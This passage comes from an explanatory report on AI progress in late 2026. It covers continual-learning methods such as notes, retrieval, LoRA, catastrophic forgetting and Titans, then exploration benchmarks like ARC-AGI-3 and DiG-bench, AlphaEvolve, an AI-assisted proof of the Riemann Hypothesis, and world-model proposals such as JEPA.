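*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the same scores with a geometric mean, in which one score near zero greatly lowers the combined score. GPT-5's score for working memory, which holds information for a short time, falls from 43.8% to 1.9%. The paper does not retest the models, so the zero for memory storage still dates from October 2025 and does not describe the models of late 2026.

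### Longer contexts, notes and retrieval

The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes the possible remedies with one formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the harness stores outside them, and e for new experience. U is the procedure that updates the weights and stored information. Notes change only s, while retraining changes θ.

With notes, the assistant writes "leave refunds out of revenue" to a file, and the harness puts the file into the context every Monday. If the files become too long to include in full, the harness searches them and retrieves passages that look relevant, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Transformer compares this approach to the film *Memento*, whose hero tattoos clues on himself because he cannot form new memories. The approach can fail if the search misses the right note, if the model ignores the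 note, or if the policy changes and nobody deletes the old note.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much these methods help. They gave AI systems six series of related problems, in fields from sales forecasting to poker. In one series, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, and earns more for using fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, so that some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its experience of earlier problems, then calculated:

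gain = (r1 − r0) / (rmax − r0)

r1 is the average reward with experience, r0 is the average without it, and rmax is the highest possible. If experience raises the reward from 0.40 to 0.55 and the maximum is 1, the gain is 25%. A strong model that learns nothing has a gain of zero. The table shows seven of the twelve combinations they tested.

| Model | What it keeps from earlier problems | Gain | Cost of a run |
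|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The whole history, in context | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A history that Claude Code shortens automatically | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes that the model writes | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Memories that Mem0 extracts and retrieves | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | The whole history, in context | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | A playbook that ACE updates after each problem | 8.6% | $62.8 |
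| GPT-5.4 | Notes that the model writes | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history in context works better than dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, the full history beat the notes and the playbook but tied with Mem0. Many of the differences are within the error margins, which run from about 3 to 9 points. Claude Opus 4.7, a newer and more expensive model than Sonnet 4.6, gained only 19.5% with its whole history in context, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily learn more from experience. How a harness manages context can also matter a great deal, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games.

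Systems often held on to early mistakes despite feedback, and some memory tools saved false generalisations. A sales assistant with the same faults might save a note that a manager dislikes refunds, then leave refunds out of a report about them.

The benchmark suits long contexts because each series has only tens of problems, far less material than six months of work produces. Asawa and colleagues also did not test any method that changes the model's weights, so their results don't show whether one would do better.

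The *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, is closer to ordinary office work. Each of its 120 tasks is a job divided into five levels. Each level is a separate assignment, later levels build on earlier ones, and a system must pass one to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the 600 levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks, even though it could revise failed work once after feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.17% of the levels. Across 17 systems, the feedback and revision added a median of 5.3 percentage points.

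These scores measure how much work the systems completed, which depends on skill as well as learning. A system that learned nothing but always had a 75% chance of passing the next level would complete all five levels in about 24% of tasks and pass about 46% of all levels, very close to the best system's result. If the later levels are harder, a system with a steady pass rate could still be learning, but we could only tell by comparing it with the same system without its memory.

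*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists other new benchmarks, including AgentCL, which uses controlled series of coding and research tasks, and FutureSim, which has systems forecast world events as news arrives in chronological order. Most of these tests are less than a year old, so researchers cannot yet draw a curve of progress in continual learning like METR's curve for time horizons.

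### Small updates and catastrophic forgetting

The company could instead train the correction into the assistant's weights, but those weights also hold everything else the model knows. A model with two weights is enough to show the problem:

prediction = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

Suppose the model has learned to answer 1 when both inputs are 1, with both weights at 0.5. Its developer then trains it only on a new fact, that the answer should be 2 when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. Training raises w1 to 2 and leaves w2 at 0.5, because w2 has no effect on the new answer. The model now gets the new fact right, but its answer to the old question is 2.5 instead of 1.

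The two facts are compatible, since weights of 2 and −1 give both correct answers. Training on both facts together would have found those weights. Training on the new fact damaged the old one because they share an input. If the old fact had used only x2, training on the new one would not have affected it. In a large network, the same kind of overlap connects skills that seem unrelated. Researchers have known since 1989 that training on one task after another can wipe out earlier learning, which they call catastrophic forgetting.

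Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples into the new training, though they have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA):

W′ = W + B × A

W is a table of frozen weights, and B and A are two much thinner tables. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If B and A are each eight numbers wide, together they contain only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing them restores the original model. LoRA would probably be enough for the refund rule, but Transformer compares it to sticky notes in a cookbook, which could never turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

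*我们距离RSI还有多远？*, an article by 张 on a Chinese financial news site, reports what O'Neill and Millidge told Patel in September 2026 about repeated small updates. O'Neill said that if a company keeps updating a model for one customer or task, the model starts to lose general abilities after several hundred updates, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This happens with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy example answers, and with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model corrects the model's own attempts. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves more of the old abilities but adds little new knowledge.

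Training a model to copy an example disturbs its weights more than reinforcement learning does, because the model has to match every word. The penalty for a word to which the model gave probability p is −ln p, which is 0.7 for a probability of one half and 6.9 for one in a thousand. The pressure to change is therefore greatest where the example differs most from what the model would have written. Reinforcement learning mostly makes some of the model's existing answers more likely.

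The sales assistant would need several years to reach several hundred updates at one a week, but could reach that number in just over a year if it learned from every working day.

Millidge said that a base model eventually saturates if developers keep training it, so companies end up training a new one. He, O'Neill and Schulman expect the time between new versions to shrink from three months to a week, then a day, then an hour. They would call continual learning solved when it reaches an hour. O'Neill gave Cursor, a maker of programming tools, as an early example. Cursor tests a new version of its Composer model every five hours and releases it only if it improves on the company's internal benchmarks.

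O'Neill and Partridge think the difficulty is more fundamental, drawing on an argument of Millidge's. A memory in a neural network is useful only while the rest of the network interprets it the same way, but further learning keeps changing that interpretation. The more a model has learned, the more must be kept consistent after each update. They conclude that continual learning will work best in specialised models, such as one that handles only insurance claims. Their employer, Baseten, provides infrastructure for specialised models, so it would benefit if they are right.

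Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives a more optimistic view of forgetting. Developers already train language models in several stages with very different data, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Studies have also found that wider networks forget less, partly because the changes for different tasks overlap less. They have also found that developers can often recover a lost skill by retraining only the last layers. *Transformer*, however, cites some evidence that larger language models may forget more, so developers can't count on scale to solve the problem.

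Infinite Faculty argues that language models' weakness at cumulative learning is a bigger problem than forgetting. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, yet they don't learn a new field as efficiently as that experience might suggest. They can often pick up a new task within a session, but developers have no general method for making that learning persist.

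### Designs that change their weights during use

Test-time training partly removes the boundary between context and weights. In one version, the model keeps training on the text it is reading by predicting each next token. This compresses the text into its weights, so it does not have to store keys and values for all of it. An earlier round of training prepares the starting weights for these updates. O'Neill and Partridge report that such a model is worse at finding one detail in a long text, because compression loses information. The sales assistant might retain the manager's general style but lose an exact order number.

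Titans, a design that Google Research published in December 2024, puts a small memory network beside a larger frozen model. The memory network learns to produce the value that belongs to each key, and it updates its weights as it reads:

S′ = ηS − λ × gradient

M′ = (1 − α)M + S′

M stands for the memory's weights. The gradient is large when the memory predicts a value badly, so it measures surprise, and λ sets how much the memory changes in response. S carries some of that surprise forward, as set by η, so the memory also records what follows a surprising event. The α term makes old memories fade. The manager's first correction would change the memory a lot, and repetitions would change it less once the memory predicted them well. To use the memory the next Monday, the company would still have to save this customer's M and reload it.

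Surprise can also be a reason to learn less. A method called entropy-adaptive fine-tuning reduces the effect of training examples that contradict something the model is confident about, because those examples cause the most forgetting. O'Neill and Partridge object that a confident belief is sometimes wrong. If the assistant is sure that revenue includes refunds, the method would reduce the effect of the manager's correction.

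Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, extends the idea to several speeds. Some parts of the network change quickly to take in new information, while others change slowly to preserve what the model already knows. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. But it had only 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. When an investor asked how far the work went towards continual learning, its lead author, Ali Behrouz, said he doubted it was enough.

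Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was "not a breakthrough" and probably just made models forget a little less. Google did not test whether HOPE could acquire new skills in realistic settings. That is a serious gap, because the sales assistant has to learn a job as well as retain facts.

Sparse memory fine-tuning changes less of the network. It adds many memory slots and updates only those that respond much more to the new information than to ordinary text. This works well if the manager's reports activate slots that little else uses. However, neural networks generalise by using the same features for many purposes, so the method loses some generalisation each time it separates one piece of knowledge from the rest.

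A network that trains on a long series of tasks can also gradually lose its ability to learn new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Continual backpropagation, which Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published in 2024, addresses this by adding one step to ordinary training. From time to time, it picks a few units that contribute little and resets them to random values, like those of an untrained network, so that some units are always free for new learning.

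Resetting units keeps a network able to learn but does not by itself protect old knowledge. Sutton nevertheless thinks the ideas behind the method make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. His new company hopes to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning, but the claim has not yet been tested at that scale. According to Infinite Faculty, ordinary techniques, such as gradually shrinking unused weights, already reduce loss of plasticity considerably.

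### What companies offered by late 2026

The best-known products still learned mainly outside their models' weights. The *Continual Learning Exam* reports that systems like Codex and Claude Cowork follow predefined procedures for saving memories and skills, though they have begun to choose what to keep themselves. According to an advertisement in Patel's September podcast episode, his team uses a similar tool, xAI's Grok Bot, to suggest edits and pick clips based on a file of his preferences. The advertisement presents the tool as saving his editors time, so it has not replaced them.

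Several start-ups have gone further. Trajectory, an 18-person company worth $300 million, opened a platform that keeps retraining freely available models on user feedback, according to Inc. Russia. Its customers include Nvidia and the legal AI company Harvey. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes Engram, which aims to train a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reports that Devotion is developing separate models that learn how an organisation works and then rewrite prompts for an unchanged frontier model. The company's chief scientist, Mark Girolami, attributes the lack of continual learning mainly to how companies design and deploy AI systems, and not necessarily to a limit of the architecture.

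Notes are also cheaper than giving each user a full set of weights. A company uses its chips efficiently when one set of weights serves thousands of requests at once, and Patel estimates that the best number for a model like DeepSeek V3 is more than 2,400. If each user had a separate full set, the cost of computing could rise more than a hundredfold. Small additions like LoRA avoid most of this expense, as does sharing one set among all the staff of a large company. The sales assistant's employer might therefore get its own continually trained model long before a single freelancer could.

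Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and his Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The best system in the October results failed more than half of the exam's levels, which makes it hard to claim that this has happened. But the exam froze the models' weights, so it could not have measured any progress Anthropic had made in updating them.

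### Whether notes and frequent retraining are enough

People on the other side accept that current systems learn badly from experience but doubt that this calls for a new kind of model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Mowshowitz argues that language models would be transformational even if they never learned continually.

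Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's essay that people probably learn on the job through a process much like reinforcement learning, in which they notice that something went well or badly and adjust. AI models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also thought a little reinforcement learning fine-tuning would solve Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet made this easy to use. For software engineering, he thought other weaknesses mattered more.

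Another reply came from a contributor to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. In that scenario, developers retrain a model on its recent work every week, and eventually every day, until AI systems that do research find a more elegant method. The contributor gave even odds of flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. Infinite Faculty also suggests that notes, retrieval and regular retraining together could be enough, as smaller models become capable and cheaper to update. But it suggests they might also fall short, because natural learning has no sharp boundary between the present moment and long-term memory.

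The sales assistant suggests a test that could separate these views. Researchers could have four versions of it do the same job for six months at a company that none of them has seen before:

- one with no memory between sessions
- one with notes and retrieval
- one with notes and weekly retraining of an ordinary transformer
- one with a design such as Titans, which changes some of its weights as it works

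A new employee would do the same job for comparison. Every month, the researchers would score all five on fresh reports, with separate marks for following stated rules and for judgement that the manager had never written down. They would give every version the same budget and check that the retrained versions had kept their general skills.

If notes are enough, the second version should keep up with the employee on judgement as well as rules. If Patel is right, it will follow the refund rule, but its judgement will stop improving after a few weeks. Weekly retraining might then close the gap, which would mean that the model has to learn from experience by updating its weights but can still be a transformer. A new architecture would be necessary only if retraining also failed, because the model forgot too much or needed too many examples, and a different design succeeded.

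## Whether iterative exploration needs a new architecture

Persistent memory lets a system keep what it has learned, but the system has to learn it first. In an unfamiliar situation, with no manual or colleague to consult, it has to act, watch what happens and revise its guesses, often over many rounds. Many researchers doubted that language models could do this, because the models learn mainly from what people have already written. Results from 2026 remove much of that doubt for problems with a definite goal, but much less for problems where someone still has to find the goal.

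### Four parts of exploration

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a short text game. The player has already learned to build bridges, then meets a barrier three characters wide that the usual bridge can't cross. The player experiments in a practice mode and discovers that standing on a "~" while building makes the bridge three times as long. By then it is too late to win the level, so the player lets the remaining steps run out, starts again, carries the "~" to the barrier and crosses.

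The player had to choose what to try, and picked experiments that did not lead directly to the exit. Learning from the result meant noticing the longer bridge, and revising a guess meant giving up the idea that bridges have a fixed length. The player also had to work out that the goal was to reach the letter g, which was not in the instructions. That goal had a right answer because the game's designer had chosen it. In open research there may be no designer, and someone has to decide what is worth aiming at.

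Before 2026, researchers thought language models were weak at exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a yearly AI competition, listed all four among the new capabilities that an interactive test would require. The best entry in a 2025 preview of that test was a small image-processing network, not a language model. It learned by reinforcement which actions would change the screen, and it scored 12.58%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, took the gap between this score and human performance as evidence that even systems good at static reasoning lack autonomous learning.

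The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) offers the explanation that reasoning models can automate a kind of work if they already know enough about the field and can check their answers exactly. In an unfamiliar game, they have little relevant knowledge to recall and few signs of whether a move helped.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games designed by François Chollet and released in March 2026 by the foundation he co-founded with Mike Knoop. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, then presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. The games contain no instructions, words or numbers, and avoid conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Only 25 of the games are public. The private ones are harder and use mostly different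 mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI takes, and h is the number a typical successful person took on a first attempt. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. The foundation stops the AI at five times the person's number of actions, where it would score 4%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is one-fifteenth of the score and the last is a third. A cap on each level limits the extra credit for using fewer actions than the person.

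Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that every tester solved every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The human action count comes only from people who completed the level, so it describes a successful player rather than an average one.

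| Date | Model | Score on private games, standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By late July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

A model would score roughly 0.50% by matching people on the first level of one game in thirteen and failing everything else. It could score 62.7% either by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people, or by playing as efficiently as people but missing some late levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* supports the second explanation. The foundation found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to solve games but waste actions.

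Training on similar games may explain part of the rise. Anthropic did not explain Opus 5's jump, and The Decoder considers specially prepared data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. The foundation had already seen signs of such training with its earlier puzzles, when Google's Gemini 3 used their number code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. A company can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions. If companies did this for ARC-AGI-3, the scores would partly measure practice at this kind of game.

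### Who deserves the credit for 99.9%

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, programs that manage what a model sees and remembers. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only what the model writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

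| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the software deserves the credit. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also objects to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%.

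OpenAI had made its case in July, when it examined Sol's poor results. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. That is room for at most about 42 frames of 4,096 cells each, and a person can take 50 actions to finish a single late level. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

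OpenAI has a good argument that these settings are fair, since they contain no hints about the games and the human testers could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. Researchers at Duke University, by contrast, built a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Such harnesses may contain much of their designers' own understanding, which is why the foundation kept them off its official leaderboard.

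But better memory can't explain all of Astra's result. Sol had the same two kinds of help and reached only 38.3%, on games easier than the private ones. Astra also scored eight times as high as Sol in the Standard harness. Changing the model and changing the harness each made a large difference, and the last 37 points required both changes.

Other teams have since reported similar results with a weaker model. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims a score of 99.95% with Opus 5, compared with the official score of 30.16%. The two scores may not cover the same games, since outsiders can freely test only the public ones. TNW reports that Nvidia's harness also let Opus 5 clear every level. If these claims are right, a model with fixed weights can explore such games very well when suitable software manages its memory.

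Astra's records show that it wrote compact notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and what to do next. In another test, where it could run code, it played a maze game with guards. It first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for guards that move, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Astra was therefore trying things, learning from the results and revising its guesses, which are three of the four parts of exploration.

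With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human action count on 96% of levels, but it was still expensive. ARC Prize spent about $18,800 on the 99.9% run, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas a human tester's basic fee was about $13 per game attempted.

In OpenAI's launch post, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, calls Astra a "meaningful step change" in how well and how efficiently a model learns new environments. TNW quotes Knoop as saying that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet." Chollet reviewed the foundation's analysis before it came out. According to the analysis, Astra can build a model of an unfamiliar game and reach its goal without instructions, but the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

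### The same ability in plain text

DiG-bench tests discovery without making models read a large coloured grid. Its 70 games hide their rules and goals, as ARC-AGI-3's do, but each observation is a short string of characters, and most games fit within a model's context window. Battleday and colleagues also translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, beat all five in about as many steps as people took. Five games are a small sample, but the result suggests that part of the low score in March was due to the grid format.

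The same model won only 18 of the 70 games that Battleday and colleagues designed. It won 69 when they told it the rules and winning conditions but no strategies. So it could plan and carry out a solution in almost every game, and its main difficulty was finding out how the games worked.

Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the games with only a basic harness and without being told the rules. The Prime Agent harness had scored 95.5% with Opus 5 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but it did not improve results on the hardest 20 text games. Two other models also did no better with more elaborate harnesses. Harnesses may therefore have helped on ARC-AGI-3 mainly by handling large grids and long histories, while choosing good experiments depended on the model.

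Models using the basic harness won only 9 of the 20 hardest games, even counting the best result from any model on each game, while at least one person beat each game at the first attempt. The comparison favours people, because Battleday and colleagues recruited many players who enjoy puzzles and needed only one of them to succeed. Most models also had only one try at each game, and the tests ended in August, before Astra's release.

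The increase from 18 wins to 50 suggests that language models can get much better at finding hidden rules without an entirely different kind of system. It does not show whether further progress will be as easy, or which training changes caused the improvement.

### Loops that propose, test and select

Another way to explore is to put a language model inside a program that runs many rounds of trial and error. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) is the best-known example. A user supplies a working program and a second program that gives it a score. The system then repeats four steps:

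1. It picks some of the better programs found so far.
2. Gemini models suggest changes to them.
3. The scoring program tests each new version.
4. The system saves promising versions as starting points for later rounds.

The scoring program lets the system make progress even when its suggestions rarely work. If one suggestion in a thousand is an improvement, 1,000 independent suggestions have a 63% chance of including at least one improvement, and 5,000 have a more than 99% chance. Someone who couldn't test them would have to pick one at random, with a 0.1% chance of success. The loop also learns, in a limited sense, because each improvement changes where the next round begins.

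AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, which applied a 1969 algorithm twice, used 49. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign work to Google's computers, and this method recovered on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. In both cases the goal was clear and a computer could measure success.

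Such a loop is a new use of an old paradigm, by the definition used so far. The language model's weights do not change, and developers scale up test-time compute. Random changes and selection are also much older than language models. The model suggests better changes than random ones because it can read a program and guess which change might help.

But a technique can begin outside the model and later become part of how developers train it. The ARC Prize Foundation gives the example of chain-of-thought, which began as a way to prompt GPT-3 to write out its reasoning. OpenAI later turned the idea into o1. A loop like AlphaEvolve's could also become part of training if developers used its successful experiments to train the next model. The loop would then be a form of reinforcement learning, and the next model might still be a transformer.

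### Research problems with no known answer

Open research problems may have no solution within reach, unlike games and optimisation problems, where there is a way to succeed. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set tests AI on 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. AI solved two of the 68 (3%) at a fixed budget.

That figure is useful because famous successes rarely come with a count of failures. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October 2026. Such a list shows that AI can solve many open problems, but not how often it fails when someone else picks the problem and limits the spending. The low success rate doesn't show that a different architecture would do better, since a human expert with a small budget would probably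 also solve few of the 68.

Success in open-ended AI research depends more on judgement than it does in mathematics, which offers a clear test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on unpublished research questions from two projects for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

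Two projects are too few to establish a success rate, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Still, the agents failed on a part of the work that benchmarks don't usually measure. They could build and run experiments, but what they produced did not satisfy the people who knew what the question was meant to achieve.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The proof that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released on 20 November is the strongest evidence that AI can explore within a stated goal. The Riemann Hypothesis describes where a certain function equals zero, and therefore how prime numbers are spread among other numbers. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language.

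A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains a large library of mathematics in Lean, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement. Checking the statement matters because software can confirm a flawless proof of the wrong one. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the standard version. On 26 November, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shortened, 76,000-line proof and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

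The computer checks give strong reason to believe the result, but as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted, no human fully understands the proof. Rubinstein has used AI systems from three companies to write an account for human readers, which was 265 pages long and still incomplete on 22 November. In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize for a solution.

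Alpöge and Claude divided the exploration between them. In the note quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he saw two promising ideas work together in a simpler setting and steered Claude towards a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then supplied tens of steps that amazed him, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* adds that Alpöge was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared their partnership to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces.

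The same report describes an incomplete draft of an entirely different proof, which Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome, released the same day. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. If his proof holds up, people would have reached the result without AI, though probably later. That would weaken the claim that only AI could have found a proof, though it would not diminish Claude's contribution.

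Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, concludes from the result that the gaps between AI and far superhuman performance in every field "are no longer intelligence" but specialist know-how, "plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). But experimentation is a large part of what exploration tests are supposed to measure. Williams raises the opposite possibility, that the intelligence behind the proof does not extend far beyond subjects such as mathematics and code. A computer can reject a wrong step in mathematics within moments, while an experimental biologist may wait months for a result and then struggle to interpret it.

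### Goals that someone has to find

In the September conversation with Patel, which 张 reports, Charlie O'Neill distinguished research that optimises a clearly stated goal from open-ended science, in which nobody can specify the goal beforehand. He thinks a change of paradigm needs open-ended science. DeepMind once hoped to reach intelligence through games, while Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to train a model to predict the next piece of text. O'Neill regards Radford's choice as a leap of human intuition, not a product of optimisation.

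The table applies his distinction to the evidence.

| Case | Who set the goal | How the system could tell it was succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench | The designers, who hid it | By completing levels |
| AlphaEvolve | The user | By a computed score |
| Erdős problems | Mathematicians | By finding a valid proof or answer |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The original researchers | Mostly by its own judgement |
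| Riemann Hypothesis | Riemann, in 1859 | By checking each step in Lean |

AI has done best where it could test its own progress. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had the least information to guide them, and they did badly. So did the models that METR asked to design new AI evaluations. These cases fit O'Neill's view, but none is a pure test of it, because people still set the overall task.

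The Riemann proof also shows that the two kinds of research overlap. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians valued the problem partly because they expected a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a link between previously unconnected areas. Someone working on such a problem has to invent smaller goals, such as an object to construct or an easier case to solve first. Claude seems to have done some of this, though Alpöge chose the general direction. Williams cautions that the proof is still too long and rough for mathematicians to tell how many of its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

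An earlier result comes closer to showing AI achieving a goal that nobody had set. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had improved a related result as an unintended by-product. Claude offered to write up the findings as a paper and recommended that a number theorist check them. Researchers do something similar when they recognise that a failed attempt contains something worth publishing. However, number theorists already knew that improving this result would be valuable, so Claude did not have to discover a new standard of success.

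Even experts can find such a standard hard to recognise. John Schulman recalled that in OpenAI's early days, some researchers thought next-word prediction would not lead to intelligence. They expected noise to drown out the interesting abilities, which accounted for only a small part of the prediction error. A loop that kept only the ideas those researchers rated highly might have discarded next-word prediction, the most productive goal in the field.

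According to Beren Millidge of Zyphra, a self-directed system would have to propose a goal, pursue it, judge the result and propose another, and keep this up for a long time without going astray. A language model can already carry out each of these steps in some form. The value of a new goal, though, may become clear only after years of work, so there is little quick feedback for training or selection. A new architecture might produce better guesses about which goals are promising, but its developers would face the same delay in finding out which guesses were right. Failure at open-ended science is therefore weaker evidence against transformers than it first appears.

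## The candidates to succeed large language models

Most researchers who want to replace language models complain that current AI systems need far more experience than people do to learn the same thing. They disagree about the cause. Some blame what the models predict, some blame their reliance on human text, and others blame the fact that they stop learning when training ends. Their proposals therefore differ widely, and few have been tested against language models on the same task.

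### How much experience people need

The gap looks enormous in Transformer's driving comparison. The learner has 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's system has more than 200 million miles, or about 6.7 million hours at 30 miles an hour.

The usual reply is that a learner driver already has years of relevant experience. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 93,000 hours, and has spent most of them seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. If all of those hours count as training, Waymo's system has had only about 70 times as much, or at least several hundred times as much if its billions of simulated miles are included.

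Evolution arguably counts too, since it shaped the eyes, balance and fear of collisions that drivers rely on. In his February interview with Patel, Amodei placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime, because a language model, unlike a brain, starts from random weights.

But evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each come to 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2,700 times as much space. The genome has room for a rough layout of the brain, some instincts and an efficient way of learning, which the critics hope to find. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, but not why they learn mathematics or programming quickly, since both are too recent.

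The gap is also large in language. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, and the largest training sets of 2024 held about 100,000 times as many tokens. This comparison also exaggerates the gap, because the models learned dozens of languages and much of the web's factual content from that data. Even so, evolution and a person's earlier experience explain the gap in driving better than the gap in language.

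### World models and JEPA

LeCun thinks people learn quickly because they have a world model, an internal sense of how a situation will change if they act. A system with a good world model could simulate actions before taking them. His design for learning one is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A video generator has to predict every pixel, including the position of each blade of grass. JEPA instead predicts a more abstract description of the scene, which can leave out unpredictable details.

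Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested the idea on robots at Meta, with LeCun among the co-authors. An encoder, E, turns video into lists of numbers that describe it. During training, the researchers hide parts of a video, and a predictor, P, tries to work out the description of the hidden parts:

error = | P(E(x)) − E′(y) |

Here x is the visible part, y is the complete video, and E′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Without this copy and a rule that stops training from adjusting it directly, the encoder could reach zero error by giving every video the same description, and the model would learn nothing.

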